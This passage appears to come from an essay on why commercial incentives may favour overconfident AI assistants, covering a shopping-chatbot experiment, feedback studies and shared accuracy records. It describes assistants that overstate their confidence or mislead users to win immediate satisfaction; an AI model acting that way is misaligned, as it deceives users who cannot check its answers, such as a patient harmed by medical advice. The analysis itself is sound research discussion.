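A company might lose customers if its assistant admitted doubt while a competitor's sounded sure. *Position* (2026), whose full title calls for language models "Optimized For Our Well-Being", argues that usage-based pricing and targets for keeping users reward quick, easy conversations, while companies rarely measure longer-term results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examine the related danger that models become misaligned when they compete for audiences.

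The shopping experiment suggests that this loss can be small. People's immediate satisfaction was only 0.05 points lower with the chatbot trained on hindsight, and their satisfaction after learning the outcome was more than a point higher. A shop that has to pay for returns would have reason to prefer that chatbot. But the shop's customers find out whether their television has 8K resolution, while the woman may never learn that ibuprofen strained her kidneys. A company has less to lose from misleading her than from misleading a customer who can demand a refund.

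Measuring satisfaction over a longer period doesn't fully solve this problem. Denton and colleagues describe how platforms that recommend videos and posts moved from counting clicks to estimating long-term value, mostly by measuring whether people kept using the platform. But people may keep using a platform because it benefits them or because they find it hard to stop.

Competition could favour calibrated assistants where buyers can test them. A hospital choosing an assistant for its staff can compare its stated confidence with its accuracy on hundreds of questions before signing a contract. Most individual users can't run such a test, so they are more likely to judge an assistant by how it sounds.

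### Could feedback teach people to prefer calibrated advice?

In the weight-guessing experiments by Sah and colleagues, free feedback made people judge advisers by their accuracy instead of their confidence. In the shopping experiment, learning the outcome cut satisfaction with the misleading chatbot by more than a point. In both cases, people changed their opinion of an adviser they had just used, but this doesn't show that they would choose a better-calibrated adviser for their next question.

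The more an assistant exaggerates its confidence, the fewer answers people need to check to notice. Suppose it claims 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. A user who checks ten answers will find about three mistakes. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would make three or more mistakes in ten answers only about 1% of the time, so ten checks would often be enough to raise suspicion. If the assistant claims 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a user would need to check roughly 80 answers before the gap was about twice what chance alone typically produces. Few people will check that many, so they are unlikely to notice mild overconfidence from their own experience.

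A company could combine checks from many users and show the record next to each answer, for example by stating that 71% of similar answers given with 70% confidence were right. Users would then benefit from thousands of checks without making any themselves. They would still have to believe the record, and the checked answers would have to be similar enough to the one they were reading. A good record on questions about common painkillers is weak evidence of accuracy on a rare combination of drugs.

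To test this, researchers could show such a record to a random half of an assistant's users for several weeks, then let all the users choose between a calibrated and an overconfident assistant for new questions. If users who had seen the record chose the calibrated assistant more often, developers could expect those users' ordinary preference labels to reward calibration too. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published.
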